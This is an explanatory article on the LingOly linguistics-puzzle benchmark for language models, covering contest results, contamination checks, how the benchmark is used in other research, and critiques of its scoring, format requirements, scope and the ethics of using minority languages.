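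Open models were well behind. The best, Kimi K2.6, had an automatic score of 45.2, but the jury did not grade it. The jury instead graded a mid-size open system that combined four models by choosing the best answer to each task, which requires knowing the solutions. That system scored 33.5, below the 39.8 that Qwen 3.8 27B scored on its own. The paper's text names Gemma 4 31B as the best mid-size model, with 23.2, but its results table shows both Qwen 3.8 27B and Glimmer 30B far ahead.

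Scores in the restricted competition depended heavily on how a model was run. Each of the 46 teams could use only one modest graphics processor for at most 30 minutes. The winner scored 19.8 with the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that scored 9.4 when the organisers ran it. Successful teams lowered a setting that discourages repeated characters, which are common in these languages, and replaced the model's first answer only when several later attempts agreed on a different one. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning lowered scores by about 1.6 points on average. Sánchez and colleagues explain that this was because the reasoning used up the time limit and made the answers hard to find in the text.

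### Did the models already know the languages?

Sánchez and colleagues conclude that knowledge of the languages does not explain which models succeeded. They gave nine large models a multiple-choice quiz with 33 questions about the languages' background and 40 that required picking out a real word. Claude Opus 4.8, the best at the puzzles, came seventh on the quiz with an average of 68.7%. Kimi K2.6 came first with 83.2%. The correlation between quiz and puzzle scores was 0.38, which could easily be due to chance with only nine models.

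The amount of text online in a language did not predict the models' performance well either. Two large collections of web pages contain some Yup'ik and Yélî Dnye, but less than a megabyte of each language. The models did well on Yup'ik, but Yélî Dnye was their hardest problem.

Scores did not drop significantly on average when the team removed the languages' names and background, but this result is less conclusive. Claude's score fell by 3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 15 to a gain of 10, so a sizeable effect is still possible. Yélî Dnye was the only language for which scores dropped significantly across the models, by an average of 5.8 points. Its name was a clue, because *dnye* means "language" and one of the items to translate was "English language".

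## How has it been received, used and criticised?

According to the NeurIPS programme, LingOly was presented in a talk on 12 December 2024, in a session on natural language processing. The conference's *Fact Sheet* (2024) reports that the datasets and benchmarks track accepted 460 of 1,820 submissions, about a quarter. Talks were much rarer, with 69 oral sessions for 4,497 accepted papers across the whole conference. The track's best paper award went to PRISM, a dataset of feedback on language models from people in 75 countries, which Bean, Hale and Kirk had also worked on. LingOly does not appear to have had notable press coverage, and its audience has mostly been researchers who build and run benchmarks.

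### Use in other research

Two public libraries make LingOly easy to run. One is the evaluation harness of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, which runs many benchmarks through the same program. EleutherAI's documentation lists three LingOly tasks: one with the examples, one without them, and one that runs both and computes the difference. According to release notes reproduced by Safety, a service that checks software packages for vulnerabilities, the tasks came from the account "am-bean". The same account hosts LingOly's own code, so the benchmark's presence in the harness is not evidence of outside demand.

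The other library is Inspect Evals, which uses the prompts, data and answer processing from the original LingOly code. Inspect Evals lists updates to its version of LingOly in December 2025 and February 2026, so someone still maintains it.

Stanford AIMS Lab has archived 11 models' answers to every part of the puzzles, along with the full prompts and whether each prompt included the examples. Researchers can use the archive to study which parts models get wrong without paying to run them again. It labels LingOly as not yet saturated, meaning that models still have room to improve. But if these are the same 11 models that Bean and colleagues tested in 2024, this label is weak evidence about current models.

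Majmudar and Filatova used LingOly's puzzles as examples for generating new ones. They gave GPT-4o and o1 a list of principles for good puzzles and asked for puzzles on Greek, Gujarati and Spanish. Each prompt included zero, one or four LingOly puzzles, all easy morphology puzzles with solutions. Majmudar and Filatova judged six of the 18 resulting puzzles valid. Of the rest, seven required outside knowledge, four only asked for translations already given in the puzzle, and one had an error in Gujarati negation.

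Including example puzzles from LingOly did not clearly help the models generate valid puzzles. Three of the six puzzles generated without an example were valid, compared with none of the six based on one example and three of the six based on four. The single example was a Lithuanian puzzle written as a conversation between friends, and all six puzzles based on it took the same form. The valid puzzles were too easy for an olympiad. Newer models may do better than GPT-4o and o1.

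### Judging LingOly by its lead author's standards

Most criticism of LingOly concerns its construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it claims to measure. Bean and Mayne, who co-wrote LingOly, later worked on *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of construct validity in language model benchmarks. For the review, 29 experts examined 445 benchmarks, and the paper makes eight recommendations.

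LingOly follows some of the reviewers' recommendations. They recommend defining the ability being tested, and they cite LingOly for defining reasoning as something other than repeating a memorised answer. They also recommend including checks for contamination, and LingOly's no-context baseline is one such check. Other recommendations match objections critics have raised.

### Exact match and hidden reasoning

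Lian, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LOBSTER*, object that exact-match scoring checks only the final answer, so it cannot distinguish a model that found the rule from one that guessed, and it gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. Stefanova and Georgiev (2026) make the same case in a Bulgarian conference paper, *Evaluating Systematic Linguistic Reasoning in Large Language Models via Linguistics Olympiad Problems*. They cite research on number systems where models often gave correct answers without working out the arithmetic behind the number words, such as multiplication by twenty.

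Both teams want to grade explanations too. LOBSTER uses 96 IOL problems and by default gives half the marks for answers and half for explanations. Lian and colleagues turn each official solution into a checklist of rules, and a language model counts how many of them the solver's explanation describes correctly. Stefanova and Georgiev propose that experts rate the reasoning from 0 to 1, which then counts for 30% of the score:

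problem score = 0.7 × answer accuracy + 0.3 × reasoning quality

The choice of method makes a large difference in extreme cases. The table assumes that LOBSTER's users also mark answers by exact match, although they can choose other measures.

| Solver's work | LingOly | LOBSTER | Stefanova and Georgiev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer right, no valid explanation | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Every rule explained, no answer exactly right | 0 | 0.5 | at most 0.3 |

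Khouja and colleagues answer with their Ulwa example, in which partial credit would reward copying. Claude Opus 4.1 wrongly answered *kahmana*, which is only two letters short of the correct nine-letter answer, *kahmanama*, so a score based on missing letters would be about 78%. A solver who just copied *kahma* ("iguana") from the sheet would get about 56%.

This is a good argument against giving credit for shared letters. It does not address the complaint about hidden reasoning, because marks for an explanation do not depend on how many letters an answer shares with the official one. Khouja and colleagues accept that exact match gives little insight into why models fail, and suggest that future scores could credit correct intermediate steps.

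It is hard to find a suitable marker for models' explanations. When Khouja and colleagues used language models to analyse other models' reasoning, the graders missed errors and flagged correct steps. Comparing an explanation with a checklist is probably easier than finding errors unaided, so this result does not refute LOBSTER's method. Human experts are more reliable but slow. The IOL jury graded five AI systems on five problems in 2026, whereas exact match can score any number of models on all 1,133 parts of LingOly with almost no effort.

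### The JSON requirement

LingOly instructs models to format their response as a JSON file, so a model can solve a puzzle and still lose the marks because a program cannot read its answer. The instruction may also discourage working, since a model without a separate reasoning stage that follows it literally has to answer without writing out any steps. LingOly-TOO instead asks the model to finish its answer with JSON, which leaves room for those steps.

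The IOL-AI Challenge, the 2026 contest on unpublished IOL problems, provides some evidence that formatting requirements can lower scores. Sánchez and colleagues compared runs by the same teams with and without various techniques, and found that asking small models for JSON lowered scores by 4.7 points, a large loss given that the winner scored 19.8. Retrying badly formatted answers gained about 1.4 points. These were not controlled experiments, and teams may have changed other things between runs. Claude Opus 4.8, a strong model, also had trouble with formatting on the same problems.

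Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks in their review require structured formats such as JSON. They recommend testing the ability to follow a format separately and allowing retries. They also cite LingOly when they warn that complex instructions can lower weaker models' scores disproportionately.

A possible reply is that following complex instructions is one of the two abilities LingOly sets out to test. That reply works for instructions that belong to the puzzle, such as keeping the Turkish *i* and *ı* distinct, but less well for JSON, which is there to make automatic marking easier. Khouja and colleagues wanted LingOly-TOO to measure reasoning and not instruction-following, so they used rules to repair badly formatted answers before scoring and marked an answer wrong for its formatting only if it remained unreadable.

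The scoring program can also have bugs. One release of EleutherAI's harness added LingOly, and the next fixed "scoring bugs for smaller models", according to the release notes reproduced by Safety. Small models' scores from the two versions may therefore not be comparable.

### Public puzzles and answers

A model may have seen a puzzle's answers on UKLO's website, even if the puzzle's language is rare. Bean and colleagues warn that reusing human exams makes such exposure more likely, and 38.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed reuse exams or earlier datasets. They recommend writing new questions where possible and keeping some unpublished.

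According to Stanford AIMS Lab, the dataset's licence allows people to use the questions only for benchmarking language models. But the licence cannot keep the puzzles out of training data, because they are also available from UKLO.

Chi, Malchev and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem in *ModeLing* by writing their own puzzles in languages with very little text. They found no sign that popular models had already seen the puzzles. New puzzles offer better protection than rare languages alone, but the protection weakens once the puzzles are online. Linguists also have to write and check each puzzle, and in Majmudar and Filatova's experiment models were not yet much help with this.

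Stefanova and Georgiev's proposal has the same weakness as LingOly, because a model could have memorised a problem's published solution even if it knew nothing else about the language. They would use only languages with very little digital text, so that models cannot rely on earlier exposure, but they also require every problem to have a published solution. They plan to reserve recent problems for evaluation, but this helps only with models trained before those problems appeared.

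LingOly's no-context baseline can detect when a model reproduces a memorised answer without seeing the examples, but not when the model needs the full puzzle sheet to do so. LingOly-TOO handles both cases by respelling the languages, which makes the memorised answer incorrect. Bean and colleagues cite LingOly-TOO as an example of how benchmark builders can keep a benchmark up to date by generating test items with a fixed procedure.

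### One contest, text only

LingOly leaves out image-based puzzles, non-Latin scripts and open-ended questions so that a program can mark the answers. Lian and colleagues note that this kind of filter can exclude IOL problems that use maps, family trees or writing systems that computers cannot yet fully represent as text. LOBSTER keeps some of these problems by describing family trees in words, but it also drops those that depend entirely on images.

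Drawing all of LingOly's puzzles from one contest may limit how far its results generalise. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score does not predict how well it will handle larger numbers.

The setters of the UK Linguistics Olympiad (UKLO) probably choose examples that lead to a clear answer within the time limit, whereas a linguist documenting a language has to deal with irregular forms, speakers' mistakes and missing evidence. A model could therefore do well on LingOly and still be poor at documenting a language.

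Khouja and colleagues describe LingOly-TOO as a test of inductive and deductive reasoning in written language, not of reasoning in general. They still expect improvements on it to carry over to some other kinds of reasoning, and note that models trained to reason, which have made progress in mathematics and coding, also do better on these puzzles. This suggests a link between these abilities, but such models also differ from older ones in other ways.

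### Minority languages as test material

Many of the languages in LingOly are spoken by small communities, which may gain little from a test of AI models. In their ethics statement for LingOly-TOO, Khouja and colleagues acknowledge concerns that using these languages could exploit or otherwise harm their speakers.

The team replies that puzzle setters either are native speakers or work from published sources such as short grammars, and that in these cases the communities have already consented to a linguist publishing information about their language. The team adapted existing puzzles and wrote nothing new in the languages. Respelling does not change the grammar or the meanings of words, and the team did not respell the names of people, deities or sacred places. After the human trial, the team told participants which language they had studied and who speaks it.

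The argument from consent is open to question because the statement does not cite agreements for particular languages, and a community that allowed a linguist to publish a grammar may never have considered its use in testing AI. Inspect Evals prints the respelled Turkish puzzle in full, although Khouja and colleagues write that the respelled versions are not publicly available.

Majmudar and Filatova value linguistic puzzles because they can spread knowledge of rare and little-studied languages. Students who attempt UKLO's Beja puzzle, for example, learn who speaks Beja and where. LingOly-TOO removes that background, so it offers much less of this benefit.
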